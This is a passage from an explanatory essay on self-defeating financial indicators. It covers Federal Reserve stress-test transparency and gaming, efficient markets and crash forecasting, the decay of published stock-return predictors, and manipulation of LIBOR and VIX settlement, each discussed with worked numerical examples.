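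*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), by Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott, applies similar reasoning to bank supervisors. Let V be the value of a bank's shares without a rescue. Traders know V, but the supervisor sees only the share price and wants to rescue the bank if V is below 80. A rescue adds 30 to the value of the shares.

| Value without help, V | Does the supervisor want a rescue? | Price if traders expect the supervisor to get what it wants |
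|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | 70 |
| 60 | Yes | 90 |
| 75 | Yes | 105 |
| 90 | No | 90 |
| 105 | No | 105 |

A price of 90 may belong to a healthy bank or to a weak one that traders expect the supervisor to rescue, and every price from 80 up to 110 is ambiguous in this way. The supervisor could instead promise to rescue the bank whenever the price falls below 80, but at V = 60 no price would then be correct. If the price were 60, the supervisor would rescue the bank and the shares would be worth 90, but if the price were 90, there would be no rescue and they would be worth 60. This is another case in which no correct forecast exists because the response changes abruptly at a threshold.

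The supervisor can use the price if it also has its own information. The two possible values behind an ambiguous price always differ by 30, so the supervisor can tell them apart with an estimate of V that is always off by less than 15. A stress test can supply such an estimate. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott also discuss a separate security that pays out if the supervisor intervenes. It would trade near its full value at V = 60 and near zero at V = 90. The rating agency Moody's does something similar by giving a bank one assessment that excludes government support and another that includes it.

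Now suppose that the supervisor acts automatically when the share price falls below 80, and that this action costs shareholders 30, for example because it forces the bank to sell new shares at a low price. If V = 90 and traders expect no action, the price is 90 and the supervisor does not act. If they expect action, the price is 60 and the supervisor acts, so both prices are correct. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang, 2015) studies bonds that turn into shares when a bank's share price falls far enough. It finds that there may be more than one correct price, or none, unless the conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders.

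### Publishing the models in advance

Publishing stress test results informs investors about the assets a bank has already chosen, but publishing the test's equations in advance lets banks choose assets that will improve their results. The reward for doing so is large in the United States, because each large bank's result has set part of its capital requirement since 2020. This part, the stress capital buffer, equals the fall in the bank's common equity ratio during the test's hypothetical recession plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. A bank whose ratio would fall from 12 to 9 percent, and whose planned dividends equal 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, needs a buffer of 3.5 percent.

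Suppose the published model predicts a loss of 6 percent on one kind of loan and 4 percent on another, but the true losses in a recession would be 6 and 7 percent. A bank that moves $50 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its projected loss by $1 billion but raises its true loss by $0.5 billion. If all large banks do the same, they will also suffer their losses at the same time.

US banks have already found ways to fit the test without full publication. In the late 2010s, Barr says, some bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These "macro hedges" reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to renew them at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr argues that full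 publication would be like "handing out the questions to the test in advance".

Secrecy can also lead banks to refuse sound loans because they do not know how the supervisor will treat them. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams (2023) weigh this against the risk of gaming and find that partial disclosure is sometimes best. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued in 2024 that worries about gaming were misplaced or much exaggerated. Banks also cannot plan their lending well when their capital requirements change for reasons they cannot work out. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" in the results, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

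The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac faced a stress test with published rules before the US government took them over in 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the regulator had not updated its model of mortgage defaults as lending changed, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. This is better evidence that published models become outdated than that firms exploit them, though an outdated model is also easier to exploit.

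### The Federal Reserve's rule of 2026

The National Law Review reported that the Federal Reserve proposed more openness in late 2017 but did not propose publishing the full models, because banks might shift towards whatever business fared best under the models and end up with similar assets. In December 2024 bank trade groups sued over the secrecy of the test, and the Federal Reserve announced changes.

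*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan, detailed in October 2025, to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of every stress test model. The public would comment on each year's scenario, and on any model change that could move one bank's capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average ratio by 0.1 points.

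In the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Board accepted that banks could use the published models to reduce their capital requirements while risks built up where the models were lenient. It still judged that the benefits of publishing them justified the drawbacks. To limit gaming, it proposed testing balance sheets as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December, so that the date would fall before the scenario was released for comment. It also proposed choosing the date for testing trading positions from a full year instead of five months, which would make it harder for banks to change their positions temporarily for the test. The earlier balance-sheet date would stop banks from adjusting to a particular scenario at the last minute, but it would do much less to stop them from adjusting to the models,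 which they can study from one year to the next.

According to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, Governor Stephen Miran supported the plan to publish the models because the test had not yet faced the scrutiny that public comment would bring. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, replied that banks would object to models that were too harsh and stay silent about those that were too lenient, so requirements would only fall. He also noted that the Board had not tried to estimate the effect of gaming and could not make the models secret again once they were public.

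Some of Barr's objections concerned the models. He calculated that proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 tests. The Board expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset most of that increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new model would rely on the industry's own estimates.

He preferred to stop using stress test results to set capital requirements and to raise the fixed requirements instead. This directly addresses Goodhart's law, because a bank would gain less by tailoring itself to the test. But he conceded that fixed requirements would reflect each bank's risks less closely, and a bank would still want a good published result for its investors.

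In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones from models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the frozen buffers ignored changes in the banks' risks. Governor Lisa Cook called the freeze necessary to preserve the test's credibility, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

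The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They largely follow the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This makes it riskier to hedge against a single expected shock. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. It expects the rules together to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half.

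Averaging alone would produce a cut of that size if each year's result were independent of the next. Each change in the average is half the difference between results two years apart, which would then typically be as large as the difference between consecutive years. The figures could therefore be smoother without the test measuring risk any better. Averaging also doesn't reduce the reward for gaming. A bank that lowers one result by 1 percentage point gets a buffer 0.5 points lower for two years instead of 1 point lower for one.

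*Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the trade groups told a federal court in Ohio on 3 December 2026 that they were dropping their suit. The 2027 test will be the first under the new rules. Researchers could then look for gaming by comparing the Federal Reserve's loss rates with the banks' own estimates and checking whether lending moves towards loans for which the Federal Reserve's rate is the lower of the two. But Barr and the Board have warned that banks may come to rely on the Federal Reserve's models instead of their own. That would gradually make the comparison useless.

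## Stock market crashes that traders try to forecast

Depositors act on warnings about a bank to avoid a loss, but stock traders can also profit from a warning by selling before prices fall. Traders search the same price records as researchers looking for critical slowing down, so their trading may make a useful sign disappear before researchers have seen enough crashes to test it.

### What the efficient-market argument rules out

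A market is efficient, in the sense that the economist Eugene Fama made standard in 1970, if prices already reflect the available information. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and everyone learns that it will fall to 70 next month. Nobody will pay 100 today for something that will soon be worth 70, so holders who want to sell find buyers only at about 70. The crash therefore comes today instead of next month. Speculators attack a doomed currency peg early for the same reason. If traders decide that the forecast for the index is baseless, they buy from anyone who sells, and the index doesn't crash.

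A forecast that gives only the probability of a crash can stay accurate after traders read it. Suppose the index will be worth 100 next month without a crash and 70 with one, and that investors ignore interest and ask for no reward for bearing risk. Today's price is then the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities.

| Chance of a crash | Price today | Gain if no crash comes | Loss if a crash comes |
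|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0% | – |
| 1% | 99.7 | 0.3% | 29.8% |
| 10% | 97 | 3.1% | 27.8% |
| 30% | 91 | 9.9% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 70 | – | 0% |

A warning that raises the estimated chance of a crash from 1 to 10 percent lowers the price by 2.7 percent at once. After that, the forecast is stable. It is still correct, but traders can't profit from it because the likely small gain and the unlikely large loss cancel out on average. The argument therefore rules out forecasts that people can trade on cheaply, but not publicly known changes in the risk of a crash.

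Under the theory, the date of a crash has to surprise investors, but the table shows that its probability does not. Critics often attribute a stronger claim to the theory. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) write that crashes in an efficient market follow large, unexpected outside shocks, so there can be no early warning signals. A better objection is that crashes often happen without any apparent news. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette observe in *Crashes as Critical Points* that even the most thorough investigations of past crashes usually fail to establish what information caused them.

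### Why traders remove autocorrelation

If daily returns have a positive lag-1 autocorrelation ρ, a rise yesterday makes a rise today slightly more likely. A trader can buy after each rise and bet on a fall after each fall. The average daily gain is ρ times the average size of a daily move, which for normally distributed returns is 0.80 times the daily volatility. With a volatility of 1 percent and ρ = 0.1, the trader earns about 0.08 percent a day before costs, or 20 percent over a year of 250 trading days. With ρ = 0.01, the gain is 0.008 percent a day, or 2 percent a year.

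The trader changes direction on about half of all days, and each change means trading twice the sum invested, so average daily trading about equals that sum. If trading costs 0.01 percent of the amount traded, the first strategy still earns about 0.07 percent a day and the second loses money. Traders who expect a rise tomorrow buy today, which makes the price rise sooner. They can keep profiting from this until ρ falls to about 0.012, where the gain only covers the cost. Computer programs now do much of this trading, and their reactions to one another's orders can also add to price swings.

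This competition is a serious problem for the theory of critical slowing down, because a recovery is a predictable return. A system with a recovery rate of 1 per day has an autocorrelation of 0.37. If an index behaved like this and stood 2 percent above its normal level, it would on average lose about 1.3 percent by the next day. Traders would sell at once. By competing for such gains, they remove the recovery, and the index wanders without a fixed level to return to. Even in calm years, the index then lacks the quick recovery that should mark a safe system, so there is little recovery that could slow down before a crash.

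*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) notes that in standard models the logarithm of a share price has an autocorrelation at or near one, which fits badly with the idea of a stable state that gradually loses its stability. The paper studies prices with the trend removed, because the autocorrelation of returns is close to zero. But subtracting a smooth trend pulls any series back towards zero, so part of the apparent recovery measured afterwards comes from the smoothing.

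### Why variance can still rise

Traders who know that an index will move about 3 percent tomorrow instead of 1 percent still don't know whether to buy or sell it, because a variance forecast doesn't predict direction. They can buy options, which gain from large moves either way, but this raises option prices (and the VIX, an index calculated from them) without making share prices less volatile. Cautious investors may sell some shares, which lowers the price until the expected return compensates the remaining holders for the risk. Variance can still remain high, and forced sales by firms with value-at-risk limits can add to it.

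Guttal and colleagues found that the variance of the detrended Dow Jones index rose strongly before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, while its autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. They counted 16 periods of strongly rising variability across 115 years. Five preceded the four crashes, four preceded smaller crises and seven were false alarms. One of the smaller crises took place in Israel in October 1983, and it seems generous to count that as a correct warning from an American share index.

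Diks and colleagues largely agree about autocorrelation. They tested six series around four crises, each over 200 and 500 trading days, and found a rise significant at the 5 percent level in only one of the 12 tests, for the S&P 500 before October 1987. Twelve independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 46 percent of the time, and this one was not significant over 500 days. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals* (2023) nevertheless reproduces the 1987 case as a promising example, with the caveat that people in financial markets act on their own predictions, which may make the system harder to predict.

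The two studies disagree about variance. Diks and colleagues found no rise in the standard deviation that was significant at the 5 percent level, though two rises came close. They suggest that the choice of crises, sample lengths and test details may explain the difference. Under the efficient-market argument, autocorrelation should not rise, but variance may or may not, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Guttal and colleagues also found that the volatility of returns, measured without removing a trend, did not rise consistently before every crash.

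Even a genuine rise in variance may not help a trader much. One of the strong signals that Guttal and colleagues count as a successful warning of the 2000 crash began in December 1995, when the Dow stood at about 5,100. The index passed 11,700 in January 2000, and its lowest close in the decline that followed was about 7,290, in October 2002. Anyone who sold at the first signal would not have been able to buy back at a lower price, even at the bottom of that decline.

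### Traders who stay in a bubble

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly. If they did, traders could not earn back what they paid for research, so they would stop doing it and the information would never reach prices. In their model, traders buy information until the advantage it gives them just covers its cost. For example, a fund that spends $1 million a year maintaining an indicator and invests $500 million based on it needs an extra return of 0.2 percent a year to break even. Trading should therefore erase warning signs in free price data more thoroughly than signs that take expensive research to find.

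A second reply is that traders need not all sell today. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier describe traders who discover one after another that shares are overpriced. None of them knows how many others have found out, and the bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold. Each trader does best to keep holding shares while the extra growth over a safe investment exceeds the expected loss from a crash. If that extra growth is 2 percent a month and a crash would cost 30 percent, holding is the better choice as long as the chance of a crash is below 6.7 percent a month.

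In this model, an event that everybody sees can make the traders sell together even if it gives them little information about what the shares are worth. A public warning could therefore burst a bubble that most professional traders already knew about. Its timing and audience would make it self-fulfilling, and its accuracy would matter much less.

Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel looked for such behaviour in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), using the holdings that hedge fund managers reported to US regulators from 1998 to 2000. The funds held a larger share of technology stocks than the market as a whole, and they cut their holdings of many individual stocks before those stocks fell. The reports leave out short positions (bets on a fall), but the funds' returns also rose and fell with technology stocks, so short positions probably did not cancel out the holdings. The data cannot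 prove that the managers thought prices were too high when they bought, but selling one stock after another before it fell suggests that they were more than lucky enthusiasts. Tiger Management, a large fund that stayed out of technology stocks, lost many of its investors and announced in March 2000, the month the NASDAQ index peaked, that it would close.

*Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, separately tests two parts of the efficient-market argument, whether booms predict crashes and whether they predict low returns. They found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which the shares of a US industry at least doubled within two years and also beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, or 53 percent, the shares fell by at least 40 percent within the next two years. Yet average returns after the 40 booms were not unusually low. These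 findings are compatible because if 53 percent of investments lose 40 percent, the others need to gain only about 45 percent for the average to be zero.

So far this supports Fama, since crash risk was predictable but low average returns were not. But Greenwood, Shleifer and You also found that booms with higher volatility, more new share issues and faster acceleration were more likely to end in a crash, and that investors could have used some of these features to improve their returns. This second result is less secure because it rests on 40 cases, several of which came from the same general booms, and because the researchers chose the features after seeing the whole record. Timing was also difficult. In the cases that crashed, prices rose about another 30 percent on average after the boom met the definition, and peaked about six months later. A share that gained 30 percent after the warning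 and then lost 40 percent would end only 22 percent below its price at the warning.

### Buyers who are paid for crash risk

In the model of Johansen and colleagues, crash risk rises steadily, everyone knows it, and nobody can profit from knowing it. Let h be the chance per month that a crash comes if it has not come yet, and κ the share of the price that a crash destroys. Holders lose κh a month to this risk on average, so they hold shares only if the price otherwise grows at the rate

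μ = κh

The higher the risk, the faster the price must rise while the crash has not come.

The risk itself comes from less rational traders who copy their friends and colleagues. They usually disagree, so buy and sell orders roughly balance. As imitation grows stronger, more of them may decide to sell at the same moment. The simplest version assumes that h feeds on itself:

dh/dt = Chᵟ

If the exponent δ is above 2, h grows without limit as a critical date approaches, but slowly enough for the price to remain finite. With δ = 3, h is inversely proportional to the square root of the time left. The next table starts 24 months before the critical date, with a monthly crash risk of 1 percent and the assumption that a crash would cut the price by a quarter.

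| Months left | Crash risk per month | Growth per month that pays for it | Price if no crash has come | Chance that none has come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.0% | 0.25% | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 106 | 79% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 1.2% | 110 | 68% |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | 113 | 62% |

A trader who sells a month before the critical date avoids the weeks when a crash is most likely, but on average the growth given up is worth as much as the losses avoided. The bubble also has a 62 percent chance of ending without a crash. Unlike the traders who erase autocorrelation, these investors create the warning sign, because the price accelerates when they demand payment for the risk.

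Johansen and colleagues also consider a loop in which a higher price makes traders more nervous, which raises the risk of a crash. Holders then demand faster price growth, and the higher price raises the risk again. In this version, the crash risk h grows in proportion to one divided by the time left before the critical date. The accumulated risk has no limit, so a crash is certain to come before that date, but traders still cannot profit because they don't know which day it will come.

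A critic's paper, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, concludes that anyone who accepts the model would be irrational to trade on its crash forecasts. This does not refute the model, but it means that a record of profits from such trading would be evidence against the model's explanation of prices. The paper also objects to the assumption of a single rational agent who is indifferent to risk.

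The curve that researchers fit to prices has seven adjustable numbers and combines accelerating growth with oscillations that become faster towards the critical date. Bree and Joseph noticed that many of the published curves slope downwards for a time, which would require a negative chance of a crash. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, call this point convincing and suggest that some bubbles may not obey the condition μ = κh. This keeps the fitted curves, but for those bubbles it removes the model's explanation of why traders would not trade on the pattern.

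The same paper limits the model to crashes that develop from a bubble. It classifies 31 extreme falls in the world's stock indices: 19 followed bubbles, 10 resulted from outside events, and two were part of Japan's long decline in the 1990s. It puts the share with internal causes at about two-thirds, though 19 out of 31 is 61 percent.

### Sealed forecasts

If a researcher publishes a crash forecast and prices then fall, the forecast may have been right or may have frightened people into selling. In November 2009, Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began an experiment that avoids this problem. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) explains that the group wrote each forecast in a file and published only the file's digital fingerprint. The fingerprint is a string of characters that does not reveal the text but would change if anyone altered the file.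 About six months later, the group released the files so that anyone could check them against the fingerprints.

The group gave "liability, ethics and speculation" as its reasons for the delay and also wanted to show that it was not picking out its successes. Sealing the forecasts kept traders from reading and reacting to them, so it tests whether a method can predict the market when its predictions are not public.

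The first round covered four assets. By the group's own account, Brazilian shares and gold changed course within the forecast periods, a European bond index had done so before the forecast, and the result for cotton was unclear. The Brazilian success is debatable. Growth stalled within the period, but the largest fall, of 11 percent in 30 days, came about two weeks after the period ended. For gold, the group gave a 90 percent probability that the bubble would end within a range of nearly 11 months. The group had not precisely defined success in advance.

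Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, sealed a larger set of forecasts in November 2010, with 27 suspected bubbles and end dates for 25 of them. They later gave at least 15 of the 25 end dates their best score and three their worst, on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". More than 20 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data the group used. The forecasts were therefore far from independent, and one general fall in the markets could have made many of them look right. Woodard and colleagues listed four measures for judging the results, but none compares the chosen assets with others in which the group saw no bubble, so the scores cannot show whether the method did better than chance.

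The group has also issued public warnings. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, says it successfully warned of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. He names successes without giving the total number of warnings, a weakness the sealed experiment was meant to remove. A group could measure the effect of publication by choosing at random which forecasts to publish and which to seal. If crashes came earlier or more often after published forecasts than after sealed ones, the difference would measure how strongly traders reacted.

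### What happens to predictors after publication

Researchers have not run that experiment on crashes, but they have measured what happens when they publish ordinary predictors of stock returns. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 predictors in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). Each predictor gives a trading rule, such as buying shares that have risen over the past year and selling those that have fallen. McLean and Pontiff compared each rule's returns during the period the original study covered, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

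Returns were 26 percent lower in the middle period and 58 percent lower after publication. A rule that earned 1 percent a month in the original data would earn 0.74 percent before publication and 0.42 percent afterwards. Journal publication cannot explain the first drop, which McLean and Pontiff treat as an upper limit on how much of the original return was a statistical accident. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the rule from the research. Returns fell less for shares that were risky or costly to trade, as one would expect from the efficient-market argument.

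In *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 39 stock markets and found that the returns from predictors fell reliably after publication only in the United States. Higher trading costs may discourage traders in other countries from acting on the predictors, but some of the American decline may also have causes other than publication.

These predictors produce a return every month, so a few years of data can show that one has weakened. But Sornette's group estimates that bubbles large enough to end in a devastating crash occur at most once or twice a decade. If publication made a crash indicator useless, researchers might need several decades to notice.

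## LIBOR and VIX: indicators moved by interested traders

Some traders hold contracts that pay according to the value of an indicator. They can profit by moving the indicator, whatever happens in the market it describes, whereas a trader who acts on a crash forecast profits only if the market does what the trader expects. LIBOR and VIX, two closely watched measures of financial stress, gave traders this opportunity. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of what large banks said they would pay to borrow from one another. VIX, which the US exchange company Cboe calculates from option prices, measures how volatile the S&P 500 share index is likely to be over the next month.

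### How banks set LIBOR

Shortly before 11 am on every London business day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow without collateral, whether or not it had borrowed anything. The data company Thomson Reuters discarded the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest. The table shows the result for 16 banks whose honest answers run from 5.01 to 5.16 percent in steps of 0.01.

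| Change in the answers | Answers that count | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.05 to 5.12 | 5.085 |
| The highest bank says 4.90 | 5.04 to 5.11 | 5.075 |
| The highest bank says 1.00 | 5.04 to 5.11 | 5.075 |
| The four highest banks say 4.90 | 5.01 to 5.08 | 5.045 |
| All 16 banks subtract 0.20 | 4.85 to 4.92 | 4.885 |

Discarding the highest and lowest rates limits how far one bank can move the average. If the bank with the highest rate submits a lower one, the average falls by one basis point whether the new rate is 4.90 or 1.00. The bank's own rate is discarded either way, but moving it from the top of the list to the bottom pushes another bank's rate out of the calculation and brings a lower one in. Discarding the extremes gives no protection when all the banks shift their rates in the same direction.

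According to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2012), LIBOR set the payments on about $350 trillion of swaps, contracts in which one side typically pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one. On a $10 billion swap, one basis point over three months is worth $250,000.

### Low answers that hid weakness

The British Bankers' Association, which ran LIBOR, published each bank's answer along with the average, so investors could read a high answer as a warning about that bank. On 3 September 2007, a few weeks after lending between banks had begun to dry up, Bloomberg published an article asking why Barclays was paying more than its peers. Barclays believed the other banks' answers were unrealistically low. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Barclays PLC* (2012) recounts that senior managers at Barclays nevertheless told the employees who submitted its rates not to put the bank's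 "head above the parapet". In practice this meant staying within ten basis points of the other banks. On 29 November the submitters thought 5.50 percent was the right answer for one maturity, but the bank submitted 5.30. The following April, its main dollar submitter was ready to pay 2.98 percent for a loan but submitted 2.74.

On 9 August 2007, a manager at the Swiss bank UBS ordered that its LIBOR submissions should "err on the low side". According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of UBS AG and UBS Securities Japan Co., Ltd*, UBS's submissions for three-month loans were in the lowest quarter of the dollar panel on 16 percent of days earlier in 2007 and on 47 percent between 9 August and the following spring. For 12-month loans, the share rose from 22 to 67 percent. UBS wrote off $10 billion of assets during those months. From June 2008, its managers kept its submissions in the middle of the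 panel almost every day, even after it had received more than $125 billion in support from Swiss and US authorities (CFTC 2012). In another order, the CFTC found that the British bank HBOS lowered its submissions in late 2008 to avoid looking desperate for cash.

Each bank had more reason to answer low when the others did, because an honest bank stood out more when the others understated their borrowing costs. A Barclays manager told the association in November 2007 that "no one will get out of the pack."

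Analysts usually judged the stress on banks by the gap between three-month LIBOR and the overnight interest rate that traders expected over the same three months. This gap was about 0.1 percentage points before August 2007, often between 0.5 and 1 in the following months, and above 3.5 in October 2008. If every bank had reported a rate 0.2 points too low, as Barclays did in the November example, the published gap would have understated the stress by between a sixth and nearly a third in late 2007, but by only about 5 percent at the peak. The average therefore still gave a clear warning in 2008. Investors who used the individual answers to tell weak banks from strong ones lost much more information, because the banks had deliberately submitted similar rates.

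### Answers shaded for profit

Traders at Barclays and UBS had been asking for submissions that suited them since at least 2005, well before anyone worried about how a submission made a bank look. They wanted a high rate on some days and a low one on others, depending on which payments were due. Barclays submitters often changed their rates by a basis point or more in response. Over three years, UBS employees made about 2,000 written requests concerning yen LIBOR, with at least one on 75 percent of the days the bank submitted a rate. UBS's leading yen trader also got brokers to give other banks false information.

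These distortions were probably small and changed direction with the traders' positions, so they did not consistently hide a warning. Traders could even have a financial reason to oppose concealment. In December 2007 a UBS manager complained that the bank's low yen submissions were costing his desk money. "A move into the middle is worth 500k," he wrote, but colleagues feared that a higher rate would damage the bank's reputation.

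Larger panels made manipulation harder. Euribor, a similar rate for euros, had more than 40 banks on its panel, and about 30 of their answers were averaged each day after trimming. A bank that changed its answer by one basis point therefore moved the average by about a thirtieth of a basis point. This may explain why a senior Barclays trader spent months recruiting traders at other banks to push down the three-month rate on 19 March 2007. He later claimed to have influenced five banks besides his own.

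Barclays paid the CFTC $200 million and UBS paid it $700 million. Both settled, generally without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the findings in those cases. British juries convicted two traders of conspiracy to defraud: Tom Hayes, formerly of UBS, in 2015, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, in 2019. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions on 23 July 2025.

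The court's reasons, summarised in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), depend on the LIBOR question, which a bank could often answer truthfully with any of a range of rates. Hayes admitted asking submitters for the rates within that range that suited his trades, but denied asking for rates they did not believe. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine. The Supreme Court held that whether a submission was genuine was a question of fact for the jury. It also said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

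By then Hayes had served five and a half years in prison, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders' fraud convictions*. Prosecutors said they would not seek a retrial, as LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025) reports. The ruling did not show that LIBOR was reliable. If a bank could honestly submit any of several rates, it could still move the average by choosing among them.

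### Why cheap options count for so much in VIX

No bank states an opinion in VIX. Cboe points out in *VIX Methodology* that the index uses no contributed data, only public option quotes. A put option pays out if the S&P 500 ends below a set level, called the strike, and a call pays out if it ends above. The calculation uses puts with strikes below the current index level and calls with strikes above it. Apart from interest and a small correction, the formula is

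(VIX/100)² = (2/T) Σ (ΔK/K²) Q(K)

Here T is the time to expiry in years, K is a strike, ΔK is the gap between neighbouring strikes, and Q(K) is the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers (the bid) and the lowest price a seller will accept (the ask). Cboe combines the results for two expiry dates to get a 30-day figure.

Dividing by K² gives options with low strikes a large weight. VIX measures percentage moves, and a 1 percent move is 50 points when the S&P 500 is at 5,000 but 25 points when it is at 2,500. An option holder's potential gain from a small move grows with the square of the move's size in points, so the formula needs four times as many options at 2,500 to give the same percentage move equal weight.

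Suppose the S&P 500 is at 5,000 and VIX is at 20. Puts with strikes from 2,500 to 3,450 cost very little because they pay out only if the index falls by more than 31% within a month. If there are 20 of these puts, with strikes 50 points apart, and each rises in price from $0.25 to $0.75, VIX rises to 20.35. The same 50-cent rise in the 20 puts with strikes from 4,050 to 5,000 would raise VIX only to 20.15, and those puts are far more expensive and more heavily traded.

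Before 2003, Cboe calculated VIX using only options with strikes close to the current index level. It then widened the range of strikes, partly to make VIX harder to manipulate through any single option, according to *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Todorov and Vilkov (2024). The new method achieved this, but it also added many options that are rarely traded.

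### The settlement dispute

Traders cannot buy VIX itself, but they can buy futures and options that pay cash according to its value on a set morning. Cboe settles these contracts against a special version of the index, described in *Modified HOSS Opening Procedures and Special Opening Quotation and Settlement Methodology* (2018). Macroption's *VIX Options Settlement* explains that this version uses the opening prices of S&P 500 options that morning, and the midpoint of the bid and ask quotes only for options that do not trade. A few trades at the opening can therefore change what every VIX contract settling that morning pays.

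Suppose a trader buys 1,000 contracts of each of the 20 cheap puts at the opening, driving their price from $0.25 to $0.75. Each contract covers 100 units of the index, so the order costs $1.5 million, and the trader loses $1 million if prices then fall back. But the settlement value rises by 0.35 points, and a VIX future pays $1,000 per point, so a trader who holds 20,000 futures gains $7 million on them. The scheme makes money for anyone who holds more than about 2,850 futures.

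*Manipulation in the VIX?* (Griffin and Shams, 2018) looked for signs of such trading in data from January 2008 to April 2015. At the moment of settlement, trading jumped in the S&P 500 options that Cboe uses to calculate VIX, but not in other S&P 500 options. The jump was larger in options with more influence on VIX.

Cboe denied that this showed manipulation. According to BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*, it argued that traders who still want exposure to volatility when their VIX futures expire replace them with S&P 500 options. To replace a future exactly, a trader has to buy the same options that Cboe uses, in the same proportions, so hedging would also concentrate trading where Griffin and Shams found it. Cboe's chairman and president defended the index again in an open letter of 23 April 2018, according to CAIA's *The CBOE and VIX* (2018). Days earlier, a large buyer had helped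 push up that month's settlement value, and some VIX options had become worth more than six times as much. An analyst at the newsletter Option Strategist thought the buyer might have been manipulating the settlement or closing a hedged position.

Griffin and Shams had tested the hedging explanation by comparing puts with calls, examining how many contracts stayed open around settlement, and studying a similar European contract that settles differently. They concluded that all three tests pointed to manipulation. The European test is less decisive than it looks because that contract settles on a half-hour average, so innocent hedgers would also spread out their trades, and no jump would appear. Griffin and Shams could see how many options changed hands but not whether the buyers also held VIX contracts, which they would need to know to distinguish manipulation from hedging.

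Investors sued Cboe and traders they could not name. A federal court in Chicago dismissed the claims against Cboe, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. These rulings concerned Cboe's liability, so they do not establish whether anyone manipulated the settlement.

### Distortion without a manipulator

On 5 February 2018, VIX rose from about 17 to 37 while the S&P 500 fell by 4 percent. Todorov and Vilkov link the jump to exchange-traded funds and notes that hold VIX futures. Some of these products are designed to deliver the opposite of the futures' daily return. Suppose one has $100 million of assets and has sold $100 million of futures. If futures rise by 20 percent, its assets fall to $80 million and its position grows to $120 million, so it must buy back $40 million of futures before the day ends to make the two equal again. A fund designed to deliver twice the daily return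 must also buy $40 million per $100 million of initial assets. Its assets grow to $140 million, so it needs a $280 million position but has only $240 million.

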